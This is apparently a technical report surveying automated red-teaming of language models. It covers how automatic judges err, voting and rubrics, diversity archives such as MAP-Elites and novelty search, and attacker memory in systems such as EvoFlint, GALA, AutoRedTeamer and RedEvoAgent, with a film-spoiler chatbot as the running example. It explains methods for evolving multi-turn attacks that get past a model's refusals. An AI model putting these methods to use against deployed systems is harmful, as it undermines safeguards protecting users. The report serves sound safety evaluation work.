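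The search also selects replies with high grades, where false positives are concentrated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a similar case, because its human labellers saw only replies that StrongREJECT, another automatic judge, had already flagged as harmful. They considered 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

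The team then balanced harmful and harmless replies and tested four other judges. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people 93.2% of the time in the original validation, was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B to direct requests and on 58% of those from Gemma-27B. The comparison is harsh because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals. It is still relevant to evolutionary search, which picks as parents the strategies whose replies a judge has already graded highly.

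### Studies of judges on multi-turn conversations

Some checks of automatic judges on conversations have been reassuring. For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts labelled 100 multi-turn attacks, and the automatic judge agreed with their majority on 98. But the judge graded only the final reply, so the study gives no error rate for a judge that grades ten replies and keeps the highest grade. The rubric measured whether the target faithfully completed the request, and the researchers warn that the rubric may underrate attacks whose harm is spread over several replies.

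*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, compared Claude Opus 5.5's safety judgments with a manual audit. The two agreed on 269 of 300 randomly chosen conversations, or 89.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 is a much newer model than GPT-4o, the judge in EvoFlint. Because the sample was random, the figure does not show how often the judge would match an audit on conversations that a search has selected for their high scores.

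In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much larger errors. They built a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations by repeatedly keeping those that automatic judges scored as successful, then asked people to label a sample of the targets' replies. One judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and the other was a small GPT model, which the paper calls GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

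| Target | Llama Guard: agreement with people | Llama Guard: harmless replies flagged | GPT judge: agreement with people | GPT judge: harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 77% | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 56% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 93% | 2% | 46% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78% | 18% | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79% | 0% | 91% | 18% |

On DeepSeek-7B, Llama Guard agreed with people 77% of the time but also flagged 60% of the harmless replies. Most of the replies in that sample were harmful, so a judge could agree often by flagging nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.145 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the same target, the GPT judge missed most of the harmful replies.

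A tester therefore cannot validate a judge on one target and assume that it works on another. Agreement between judges also varies by subject. On DeepSeek-7B, the GPT judge and a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, agreed on 91% of cases about financial crime but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal advice. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests defences against multi-turn attacks, found that the verdicts of different judges were only moderately correlated. It advises against treating the ASR from any single judge as the truth.

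Together, the studies suggest that a good judge can reach about 90% agreement or more on ordinary samples of conversations, but that performance can fall sharply when the target, topic or selection method changes. None tested EvoFlint's judge on conversations from EvoFlint's archive, so the judge's real rate of false peaks could be well below or well above 2%.

### Replies that the judge cannot score

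Judges can also return no score because a call fails or a provider blocks the content. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that testing software routinely records such attempts as failed attacks. The researchers confirmed this when they evaluated PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit.

This makes the target look safer than it is if providers block successful attacks more often than unsuccessful ones. Let *u*₁ be the share of real successes that the judge cannot score, and *u*₀ the share of failures it cannot score. The ratio of the judge's flag rate on successes to its flag rate on failures is then multiplied by (1 − *u*₁)/(1 − *u*₀). If 30% of successes and 5% of failures go unscored, this factor is 0.74, so a judge that was ten times as likely to flag a success as a failure becomes about seven times as likely.

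When unscored replies count as failures, an evolutionary search discards strategies because they worked too well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judging often led to account suspensions. Qiao and colleagues used a proprietary judge, GPT-4o, and do not report how many replies it failed to score. The simplest remedy is to record unscored replies separately, so that the tester can retry them or send them to another judge.

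### Several judges and a better rubric

In AutoRISE, Gautam and colleagues use three judges from different companies: GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a severity score from 0 to 5, and an attack counts as successful only if at least two judges say it succeeded. The researchers chose different companies to reduce the errors that models share because of similar training data.

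The benefit depends on how often the judges err on the same replies. The table continues the earlier calculation, in which each judge grades 2% of replies too high and a strategy produces 30 replies.

| Judges | Chance of at least one false peak |
|---|---|
| One judge | 45% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 3.5% |
| Majority of three, with about half of each judge's errors common to all three | 27% |
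| Majority of three, with identical errors | 45% |

The available evidence suggests that judges' errors are not independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on several behaviours and were consistently wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51 to 59% were right only 17 to 30% of the time on replies that every other judge had misjudged. These were mostly specialised safety classifiers, and large general models may share fewer errors. Even so, a tester should measure how often the judges make the same errors before relying on a vote.

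Changing the rubric can matter as much as adding judges. Gautam and colleagues first gave their three judges the StrongREJECT rubric and compared the verdicts with 1,100 human labels. On average, only 66.5% of the replies the judges flagged were harmful, because the rubric treated discussing a forbidden topic as helping with it. In the film example, it would penalise the chatbot for discussing why endings matter. With a new rubric, the judges checked whether the reply gave usable instructions or otherwise enabled harm. Precision rose to 91.3%, but the share of harmful replies the judges found fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. All three judges took part in both tests, so the improvement came from the rubric, and the comparison doesn't measure the value of voting.

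Using three judges also triples the number of gradings. A full EvoFlint search can produce up to 13,500 replies, which would need 40,500 gradings. Sending a reply to a second judge only if the first one flags it reduces this work. *Agentic Security* gives an example with 1,000 attempts, of which the first scorer flags 330, although only 45 of those are real successes. The second judge reads the 330 and removes 256 of the 285 false alarms. It reads about two-thirds fewer replies than if it graded every attempt, but it cannot recover any success that the first scorer missed.

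### Scoring again before accepting a peak

Repeated scoring can remove random errors with little extra computation. If the same judge grades each flagged reply a second time, and its errors are independent, the chance that a false peak remains falls from 45% to about 1%. Running the whole conversation again is less effective, because the judge has another 45% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the 30 new replies.

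The tester could also accept a peak only if it occurs in at least two of the three trials. This rule reduces the chance of a false peak to about 9% under the same assumptions, but it would also reject strategy D, which revealed the entire ending only once. Neither method helps when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour before counting it as broken. It also corrects ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If the measured ASR is 60% and the judge's precision is 70%, the corrected ASR is 42%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, from the highest ASR to the lowest. Precision varies between attacks and targets, so the correction needs human labels for a sample of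 flagged replies from the same attack and target.

### Judges that the search has not used

A held-out judge, one not used in the search, can show whether the search has learnt to exploit the original judge. After evolving AgenticRed against the HarmBench classifier, Yuan and colleagues scored its attacks with StrongREJECT. The average scores were 0.58 on Llama-2-7B, 0.59 on Llama-3-8B and 0.85 on Qwen3-8B. The two Llama scores were well above those of the older methods they listed, so AgenticRed's lead was not simply an effect of the first judge. But its HarmBench success rates on the same three targets were all 96% or higher, so many of the replies counted as successes were probably of limited quality.

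A held-out judge stops being independent as soon as the tester uses its scores to choose strategies. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues address this in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a general system for self-improving agents that they have not applied to red teaming. The system keeps the judge fixed for a period of search, then tests possible replacements on examples with known answers. It replaces the judge only if the tests show, with fair confidence, that the new one is better.

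The system then erases every score the old judge gave. In a control experiment that kept those scores, the new judge barely changed the ranking. Re-evaluation takes a lot of compute, so the developers replace the judge less and less often. EvoFlint could use less compute by regrading saved transcripts instead of running new conversations with the target. Either way, someone has to supply the known answers, which is one reason to use human corrections.

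### Graded scales of harm

A more detailed scale can distinguish between targets when nearly every attack succeeds. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested nine models on 989 requests about financial misconduct. Three judges labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. They also graded the severity of harmful answers and noted any legal or ethical disclaimer.

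With the researchers' settings, the score for one answer is:

0.5*S* − 0.5*H* × *w* × (1 − 0.2*d*) − 0.1*E*

*S* and *H* are the shares of judges that chose "safe alternative" and "harmful disclosure". The severity weight *w* is the average severity rating from the judges that chose "harmful disclosure", with low, medium and high counting as 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *d* is the share of judges that noticed a disclaimer, and *E* measures disagreement, from 0 when all three judges agree to 1 when each chooses a different label. A higher score means a safer conversation.

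Suppose two of the three judges decide the film chatbot revealed too much, one rating the severity medium and the other high, while the third thinks it gave a harmless summary. Without a disclaimer, the score is 0.167 − 0.278 − 0.058, or about −0.17. If all three had chosen harmful disclosure at high severity, the score would have been −0.5.

After up to five rounds of conversation, seven of the nine models had an attack success rate above 98%. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 both reached 98.9%, but their average scores were −0.341 and −0.304, which suggests that Qwen's failures were more serious. However, the judges that scored the conversations also gave the attacker feedback after every turn, which makes the scores less reliable.

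The formula would also need changes before an evolutionary search could use it. A unanimous refusal scores 0 and a unanimous safe alternative scores 0.5, because the researchers wanted to reward helpful answers. An attacker trying to lower the score would therefore count a refusal as a better result than a summary without spoilers, although neither reveals anything about the ending.

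## Keeping a varied archive of strategies

Even with a perfect judge, a search that keeps only the highest scorers quickly loses variety. Suppose a tester has 16 strategies against the film studio's chatbot and, in each generation, replaces the worse half with slightly altered copies of the better half. If the strategy about the shoot scores a little better than the others, and its copies score as well as the original, the number of versions doubles each generation. After four generations, all 16 strategies are versions of it.

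Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved simulated creatures to travel as far as possible in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. When the creatures competed on distance alone, a typical run ended with a single body plan. Language models trained to attack also tend to converge. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an attacker by plain reinforcement learning in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. It succeeded in 96% of its attempts, but its messages were nearly identical.

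### One winner per cell

The MAP-Elites algorithm, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), limits the effect of each strategy's success to one cell of a grid. The designer picks human-readable features, such as a strategy's topic and style of request, and divides each feature into categories. Each combination of categories is a cell that holds at most one strategy.

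The search picks a strategy at random from the grid, alters it, tests the new version and works out which cell it belongs to. The new version stays if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. A grid for the film chatbot might look like this, with invented scores for the best strategy in each cell:

| Subject | Asks for facts | Asks for opinions | Offers guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
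| How the crew shot the film | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Themes | 0.2 | 0.3 | empty |
| Other films | 0.1 | empty | 0.2 |

A new strategy that offers guesses about the shoot does not enter the archive with a score of 0.5, even though it would beat the occupant of every other cell. One that offers guesses about the themes enters with a score of 0.1.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty either because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. A tester therefore can't treat an empty cell as proof that the chatbot is safe from that kind of attack.

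Mouret and Clune also found some evidence that weak solutions can lead to strong ones. They evolved small neural networks for a visual task, with 20 runs per method. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary search and also found better networks overall, even though the ordinary search selected only for performance. When they traced four of the best networks back through their ancestors, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They call these data preliminary.

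### Rainbow Teaming's grid of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to single prompts. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, so a full archive held 100 prompts. To create each new prompt, the method drew an old one at random and chose a destination cell, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model then rewrote the old prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compared the target's replies to the new prompt and the one already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply was kept.

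After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest. These percentages also differ from the ASR of a whole search because they count only prompts that had won their cells.

The grid alone did not keep the prompts varied. Attack styles overlap, so one effective text with small changes can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore rejected the roughly 24% of new prompts whose wording was too close to their parent's. They measured the effect with Self-BLEU, which rises towards 1 as the prompts share more word sequences. Without the filter, the grid was still full and ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, so the prompts were less varied.

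Samvelyan and colleagues chose each prompt's cell in advance, partly because a classifier can put prompts in the wrong cell. But choosing in advance can also misfile prompts, because a prompt meant to use role play is filed under role play even if the rewriting model ignored the instruction. One of their two evaluators checked that the reply matched the risk category, but neither checked the style.

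*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) still uses a grid, which sorts attacks by strategy type, encoding method and prompt length.

### Local competition without a grid of styles

EvoFlint's grid has six risk categories but no style axis. Qiao and colleagues argue that styles of multi-turn attack do not fall into neat, predefined categories. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes more general problems with grids: the designer must set the boundaries before the search, some combinations of features may be impossible, and grids work poorly with many features.

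The number of strategies a search tests also limits how many cells an archive can usefully have. EvoFlint tests 450 new strategies in a full search. With ten styles in each risk category, its archive would have 60 cells and an average of seven or eight new strategies for each. Adding ten conversation lengths as another axis would give 600 cells, more than the number of new strategies.

Inside each risk category, EvoFlint instead uses novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley developed for their creatures. They scored each creature's novelty as its average distance to its 15 nearest neighbours in a space of height, mass and number of active joints. They also counted how many of those neighbours it outperformed. A tall, light creature thus competed with other tall, light creatures and could survive even if it was much slower than a heavy one.

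Over 15 runs, this method covered the range of body types better than a version that rewarded novelty but made all creatures compete on speed. It also came closer to the best known performance for each type. The version with global competition produced the fastest single creature, so a tester who uses local competition may get a broader archive but miss the most effective strategy.

Mouret and Clune are more critical of novelty search with local competition, which MAP-Elites beat on every measure in their neural-network trial, including best performance. They object that it lets many solutions pile up in one area, since no rule limits each area to one. Three of their four measures used the grid that MAP-Elites is designed to fill, which favours that method, but the objection about piling up applies directly to EvoFlint.

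### Testing EvoFlint's admission rule

EvoFlint calculates distance from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model derives from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. EvoFlint embeds the written description of each strategy and gives the strategy two scores:

- Novelty is the mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in the same risk category.
- Local rank is its Pareto rank on the two fitness values, ASR and peak severity, among those same neighbours. Rank 1 is the best.

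A candidate enters the archive if no member Pareto-dominates it on novelty and local rank. When a category has more than 15 members, EvoFlint removes the one with the lowest combined rank. Qiao and colleagues write that this keeps an isolated, severe strategy but removes a tenth near-copy of a dominant one, regardless of the copy's raw fitness.

A small example with *k* = 2 and invented distances shows that this is not always true. The category contains strategies about the shoot, the costumes and the soundtrack. The candidate is a reworded version of the one about the shoot, and it works better.

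| | Shoot | Costumes | Soundtrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded shoot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shoot | – | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Costumes | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

Scoring the candidate and the members together gives:

| Strategy | ASR, peak severity | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty | Local rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded shoot (candidate) | 0.67, 1.0 | Shoot, costumes | 0.30 | 1 |
| Shoot | 0.33, 0.75 | Reworded shoot, costumes | 0.25 | 2 |
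| Costumes | 0, 0.5 | Shoot, soundtrack | 0.40 | 2 |
| Soundtrack | 0, 0.25 | Costumes, shoot | 0.60 | 3 |

The costume and soundtrack strategies are more novel than the candidate, but both have a worse local rank. No member beats the candidate on both measures, so it enters the archive. The original also stays because the category is far from full, so the archive now holds two versions of the same idea.

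The candidate would enter even if it were only as fit as the original. Both would then have rank 1, and the candidate would enter because its novelty, 0.30, is higher than the original's 0.25. Such ties are common when each strategy has only three trials.

A near-copy that is fitter than its neighbours stays out of the archive only if another member also has rank 1 and is more novel. If the soundtrack strategy had scored (0.33, 1.0), for example, it would have rank 1 and a novelty of 0.60, and the reworded version would stay out.

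But the rule would also keep out new ideas. Suppose the next candidate compares the film with others and has the same fitness as the original shooting strategy. Its distance is 0.45 from both the shoot strategy and the costumes strategy, and 0.72 from the soundtrack strategy. It is further from its nearest neighbour than any archive member is from its own. The rule still rejects it, because its novelty is 0.45, while the soundtrack strategy now has a novelty of 0.56 and rank 1.

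These results depend on when EvoFlint calculates the members' scores, which Qiao and colleagues do not specify. If it scores them before the candidate arrives, the original shooting strategy has rank 1 and a novelty of 0.60, which is enough to keep its near-copy out. This protection weakens as copies accumulate, because each copy lowers the novelty of the others. By the time a tenth copy arrives, the original may be no more novel than that copy, and only a well-isolated strategy of rank 1 would keep the copy out.

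Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe other archives that enforce a minimum distance between members, so a near-copy can't be stored alongside its original. The right distance is hard to choose and varies from task to task. The researchers' own method has no fixed threshold and rewards a solution for differing from those that perform better. In the example, the original shooting strategy would lose most of its value once a fitter version existed 0.1 away. The method did well on standard tests of quality-diversity search, but they did not try it on red teaming.

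### Whether different descriptions mean different conversations

Even a perfect admission rule would only ensure that the strategies' descriptions differ. One strategy might ask the chatbot which fabrics the costume department bought for the last day, and another might ask which hospital lent the crew a corridor. Their descriptions have little in common, but both are ways to find out the ending from practical details of the final scene, and the studio could stop both with one rule. Conversely, two plans that share the description "ask how the crew shot the film" may have different phases and get quite different replies.

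The description is more like a creature's genes than its behaviour. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that well-spread behaviours correspond to well-spread genes only if the mapping between them is linear. In EvoFlint, a model fits the plan to a behaviour, the attacker improvises, and the target replies unpredictably, so the mapping is unlikely to be linear.

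The search may also exploit the novelty measure. A language model writes the descriptions, so an unusual description can make a plan score as more novel even if its method hasn't changed. Beutel and colleagues' attacker could similarly raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty.

EvoFlint could embed the transcripts, which its mutation step already uses, and compare the distances between them with the distances between descriptions. Qiao and colleagues don't report this comparison. They mention that a tester could add traits such as the number of turns to the distance measure, but they used only the descriptions. Human reviewers could also judge whether two conversations rely on the same trick.

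### Ways to measure diversity

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that low word overlap and large embedding distances between attacks don't necessarily mean the attack styles are varied. Synonyms reduce word overlap without changing the method. Embeddings reflect both the method and the subject, so one trick applied to two films can look like two tricks.

Beutel and colleagues tried to separate an attack's style from its goal. They embedded the attack goals, found the directions in embedding space that the goals accounted for, removed those directions from the attacks' embeddings, and treated what was left as style. EvoFlint avoids part of this problem because its plans leave the specific behaviour blank and compete only within one risk category.

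The table shows their results for single-message attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts on each of 654 test goals, and the ASR is calculated per attempt. Higher diversity figures mean the attacks differ more from one another.

| Attacker | ASR | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
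| With a "curiosity" reward for differing from earlier attacks in training | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With a separate goal and example for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from its previous attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the difference measured in style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker had the most varied messages but almost never succeeded, so a diversity figure means little without a success rate. The last attacker in the table had an ASR 17 points lower than plain reinforcement learning but much greater variety. It was also more varied in style than the attacker above it, but that difference is less certain because results varied considerably between training runs.

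Diversity scores can be misleading. The curiosity attacker scored about four times as high as plain reinforcement learning on both kinds of diversity, but when Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found them fairly uniform. They conclude that the field has no single agreed measure of diversity.

Wang and colleagues use a grid of risk categories and attack styles instead. Coverage is the share of cells a method fills, and the QD-Score, in its usual form, is the sum of the best scores from each cell. Wang and colleagues report gains of 27.63% in coverage and 25.97% in QD-Score over earlier methods. They trained their attackers to produce particular combinations of risk and style, so some of the gain on measures built from those two features is expected. Grid measures are easy to read, but they miss variety within a cell and depend on correct labels.

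A more practical test is to retrain the target and attack it again. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 of their archives. On 300 prompts from three other archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still achieved a rate of 39%. The archives overlapped enough that training on some protected against the others, but together they missed weaknesses that a new search found.

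### What EvoFlint's archive contained

After five generations against GPT-4o, EvoFlint's archive held 39 strategies, with between 4 and 10 in each of the six risk categories. Each entry has a name, a description, a plan in phases and a record of its ancestry. Qiao and colleagues name six of the strategies, one per category, and most of these six present the forbidden request as professional or academic work. One name ends in "v4", which suggests a fourth version, but Qiao and colleagues do not say whether the archive also contains the earlier ones.

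The archive had room for 90 strategies. If EvoFlint removes strategies only when a category is over capacity, and no category was ever larger than it was after five generations, then it never removed any. In that case, the admission rule did all the filtering and accepted fewer than 9% of the 450 new candidates. That is strict, but the count alone doesn't show whether the archive holds 39 different ideas or a dozen ideas with several variants each.

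Qiao and colleagues set out to test whether the conversations are diverse in wording and structure, and whether the archive improves over the generations. They report no numbers for either question, such as word overlap, distances between strategies or success rates by generation. Their results are a table of success rates by target, a chart of failure rates by risk category, and a description of the GPT-4o archive. They do not give the size of the archives for the other three targets. Reinforce Labs advertises that EvoFlint's strategies cover "many distinct ways a model can fail", but also gives no figure for diversity.

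The missing results by generation also make the headline ASR hard to interpret. The seed plans already covered published attack patterns, so without the success rate of the seeds alone, readers can't tell how much the five generations of evolution added. A comparison with an archive that kept the 15 fittest strategies in each category would show whether local competition helped.

Much of this would need few new conversations. For each strategy, Qiao and colleagues could count the behaviours that only it broke. If the shooting strategy and three variants all reveal the endings of the same six films, the variants add nothing. A soundtrack strategy that reveals only two endings is worth more to the studio than those variants if one of the endings is from a seventh film.

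## How the attacker learns from its own record

An archive stores the strategies that worked, but not why they worked. Suppose several generations of one family of strategies have shown that the film studio's chatbot refuses any message that mentions the final scene. Another family, which started from the soundtrack, doesn't include this information, so its conversations will run into the same refusals.

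To carry such findings forward, a model can write notes about past conversations for the attacker to read before the next ones. Developers can also train the attacker on its own results, which adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model. EvoFlint learns only through such notes, while Flint, according to Das Sarma, also uses reinforcement learning.

Neither kind of learning needs human reviewers. A company that claims its reviewers improve an attacker should therefore compare the reviewed attacker with the same attacker learning only from its own record, over the same number of conversations. If the company compared it with an attacker that learns nothing, it would credit the reviewers with gains the software could have made alone.

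### EvoFlint's insight memory

After each generation, a model reads that generation's conversations and writes one to three lessons about the target, which Qiao and colleagues call insights. A lesson might be that the target refuses questions about the final scene but answers questions about the hospital set. EvoFlint gives the high-scoring lessons to the models that fit plans to behaviours, make targeted mutations and invent new plans, so a discovery from one family of strategies can help all the others.

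Each lesson has a running score based on whether the population's results improved in the next generation. When the memory is full, EvoFlint drops low-scoring lessons. Qiao and colleagues do not give the memory's capacity. A five-generation run produces at most 15 lessons, so a memory with room for 15 would never drop any.

EvoFlint's weakness is how it assigns credit. Suppose the model writes three lessons after the second generation: the chatbot refuses questions about the final scene, it talks freely about the hospital set, and it is more helpful when a message contains "please". The first two are true, and the third is based on a coincidence. If the population's ASR then rises from 10% to 15%, all three lessons get the same credit.

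Selection alone should also raise the results, regardless of the lessons, because each generation has better parents than the last. If results rise in four generations out of five anyway, a useless lesson gets credit 80% of the time. With about 270 conversations per generation across the six risk categories and an ASR of 10%, chance would typically move the rate by 2.6 percentage points from one generation to the next. A useful lesson can lose credit if the next generation happens to contain many poor plans.

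EvoFlint has few chances to correct these mistakes. In a five-generation run, it can score a lesson from the first generation against at most four later generations, and a lesson from the fourth against only one.

EvoFlint could instead give each lesson to a random half of the new plans and compare the two halves. A separate random split for each lesson would let the same conversations test every lesson. This would separate a lesson's effect from the population's general progress, but it would still miss small effects. With 135 conversations in each half, the test could reliably detect a rise in ASR from 10% to about 22%, but not a rise to 13%.

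Qiao and colleagues report no run without the memory, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it adds to EvoFlint's results.

### Separate lessons about tactics and wording

GALA, a multi-turn attacker, ties its lessons more closely to the conversations they came from. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind EvoSynth, describe it in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*. GALA learns at two levels. After a success, it adds any new tactic to a permanent collection and updates a guide to which tactics suit which kinds of goal. After a failure, it identifies the wording that caused the problem and uses that advice only when it retries the same goal.

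If the attacker succeeds against the film chatbot on a war film, it might add asking about props to its list of tactics. If it fails on a courtroom drama, it might record advice to avoid the word "verdict" and ask how the actors playing the jury rehearsed. GALA discards that advice when it moves to another film, because advice about wording is often too specific to help elsewhere and may do harm.

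Chen, Yu and colleagues tested GALA on 100 behaviours, with up to five turns per conversation and one retry for every method. Its ASR per behaviour was 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87% on Llama-3.1-8B and 92% on Llama-3.1-70B. GOAT, the next-best method, scored six or seven percentage points lower on each model. When they switched off parts of GALA's learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 80% with no learning and 83% with either kind alone, compared with 87% with both.

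Each of those steps is only three or four behaviours out of 100, so the evidence that the two kinds of learning complement each other is weak. The target models were also already old in 2025 and easy to attack, since the version with no learning succeeded on four behaviours in five.

GALA learns from its own classification of whether a conversation succeeded, so a wrong classification can add a useless tactic to its permanent collection. When Chen, Yu and colleagues replaced the usual attacker model, Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the new attacker sometimes misclassified partial compliance as refusal and underestimated its progress. It also wrote blunter messages, and the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 51%.

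### A memory of attack choices

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stores statistics about its attacks, whereas EvoFlint and GALA store written lessons. It has a library of ready-made attacks, most of which rewrite a single prompt. People supplied four of them, and the system wrote eight more, partly by reading recent research papers. For each attack, the system records the success rate, the number of queries it takes and how often it has been used. It also records which combinations of attacks worked on which past cases. For a new case, the system looks up similar past cases, and a language model chooses the next attack.

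The memory made a large difference on GPT-4o:

| How AutoRedTeamer chose attacks | ASR | Queries per case |
|---|---|---|
| With the memory | 69% | 16 |
| Without the memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

AutoDAN-Turbo, an older system with a library of learned strategies, reached 76% on the same target. It used about 60,000 queries to build that library, while AutoRedTeamer used 82 to build its own.

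Such statistics avoid part of EvoFlint's credit problem because each result belongs to a particular attack or combination. But they have their own bias, because the system chooses which attack to use on each case. If it saves its best attack for the hardest cases, that attack will look weaker than it is.

Zhou and colleagues allowed for this by testing each of the memory's ten best combinations separately on HarmBench, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target. The best pair had an ASR of 83%, compared with 82% for the complete system, which chose a combination for each case. The pair's ASR is slightly inflated because it was the best of ten on the benchmark that had produced it. Still, on this target most of the memory's value seems to have come from finding one good combination, which a tester could use without the memory.

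### Testing a lesson before keeping it

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks tool-using AI agents that run in the coding programs Claude Code and Codex. Its attacker, GPT-4o mini, has seven tools for rewriting a prompt. Everything it has learnt is in one short document, called a skill, which ranks the tools and explains when to switch between them. RedEvoAgent keeps a revision to the skill only if it is shown to help.

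On a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, the skill develops as follows:

1. RedEvoAgent tries each tool alone on 80 training cases and records how well it works.
2. The attacker works through the same 80 cases with the current skill. RedEvoAgent credits each success to the tool the attacker used immediately before it.
3. A stronger model reads the records in batches of eight and suggests changes, which it merges into a few edits.
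4. The attacker tries the revised skill on 40 other cases. The revision replaces the current skill only if it scores higher. Otherwise, RedEvoAgent keeps a note of the failure so that later revisions can avoid it.

Steps 3 and 4 run four times, and step 2 runs again whenever a revision succeeds. The final skill is then tested on 280 cases that were not used to develop it.

The rule in step 2 corrects for the attacker's habits. If GPT-4o mini opens nearly every attempt with the same tool, that tool will appear in most successes even when another tool produced them. The rule suits attacks that rewrite a prompt, but it would be misleading in a long conversation. If the chatbot reveals the ending in answer to a question about the hospital set, the rule would credit only that question, ignoring the earlier ones that made it seem natural.

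The next table gives the ASR on the test cases, with the model MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code as the target.

| What guided the attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| No skill | 77.5% |
| General guidance written by people | 78.3% |
| Evolved skill, without step 1 | 76.9% |
| Evolved skill, without the records of past attempts | 85.0% |
| Evolved skill, without the credit rule | 87.5% |
| Complete evolved skill | 93.2% |

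The simple measurements in step 1 contributed most. Without them, four rounds of revision produced a skill that worked no better than having no skill at all. The complete skill also reduced the average number of tool calls per case from 3.0 to 1.8. The human guidance barely helped, but Zhang and colleagues had adapted it from another system's general instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how much reviewers who have studied the target's replies would help.

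RedEvoAgent was also compared with RedCodeAgent, which retrieves complete records of similar past attacks. On a second benchmark, AgentHarm, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, RedCodeAgent scored 37.5 out of 100 for harm, while sending the original request unchanged scored 47.7. Raw records can therefore distract an attacker. This is compatible with EvoFlint's use of transcripts in targeted mutation, where the model reads a conversation that the plan itself produced rather than one from a similar case.

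The check on separate cases can still accept a revision that does worse on new ones. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, the fourth revision raised the score on the 20 validation cases from 18.5 to 28.1, so RedEvoAgent accepted it, but the score on the test cases fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the revision concentrated on two tools that happened to suit the validation cases.

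Small validation sets make such errors likely. Suppose a revision and the current skill both have a true success rate of 80%. If each is run once, independently, on 40 cases, the revision has about a 44% chance of scoring higher by luck. Requiring a lead of at least four cases would reduce this to about 16%, but would also reject some real improvements.

EvoFlint could check its insights the same way, by running plans with and without a given insight on behaviours held out from the search. Qiao and colleagues do not describe splitting their 159 behaviours into a search set and a test set.

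### Training the attacker on conversations

In reinforcement learning, the attacker holds many conversations, each receives a reward, and training makes the messages from high-reward conversations more likely. This is difficult for long conversations because a single reward at the end doesn't show which messages helped. For example, a question about costumes at turn 2 may have made the success at turn 8 possible. EvoFlint's insights have a similar problem, though reinforcement learning can average over far more examples.

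DialTree-RPO handles this by building a tree of conversations. At each turn the attacker writes several possible messages, and the method discards the unsuitable ones and continues from the rest. Suppose two branches share three turns about the film's themes. The attacker then asks about the shoot in one branch and gets a partial leak, while in the other it asks for the ending and is refused. Because the branches began the same way, the difference in reward must come from what happened after they split.

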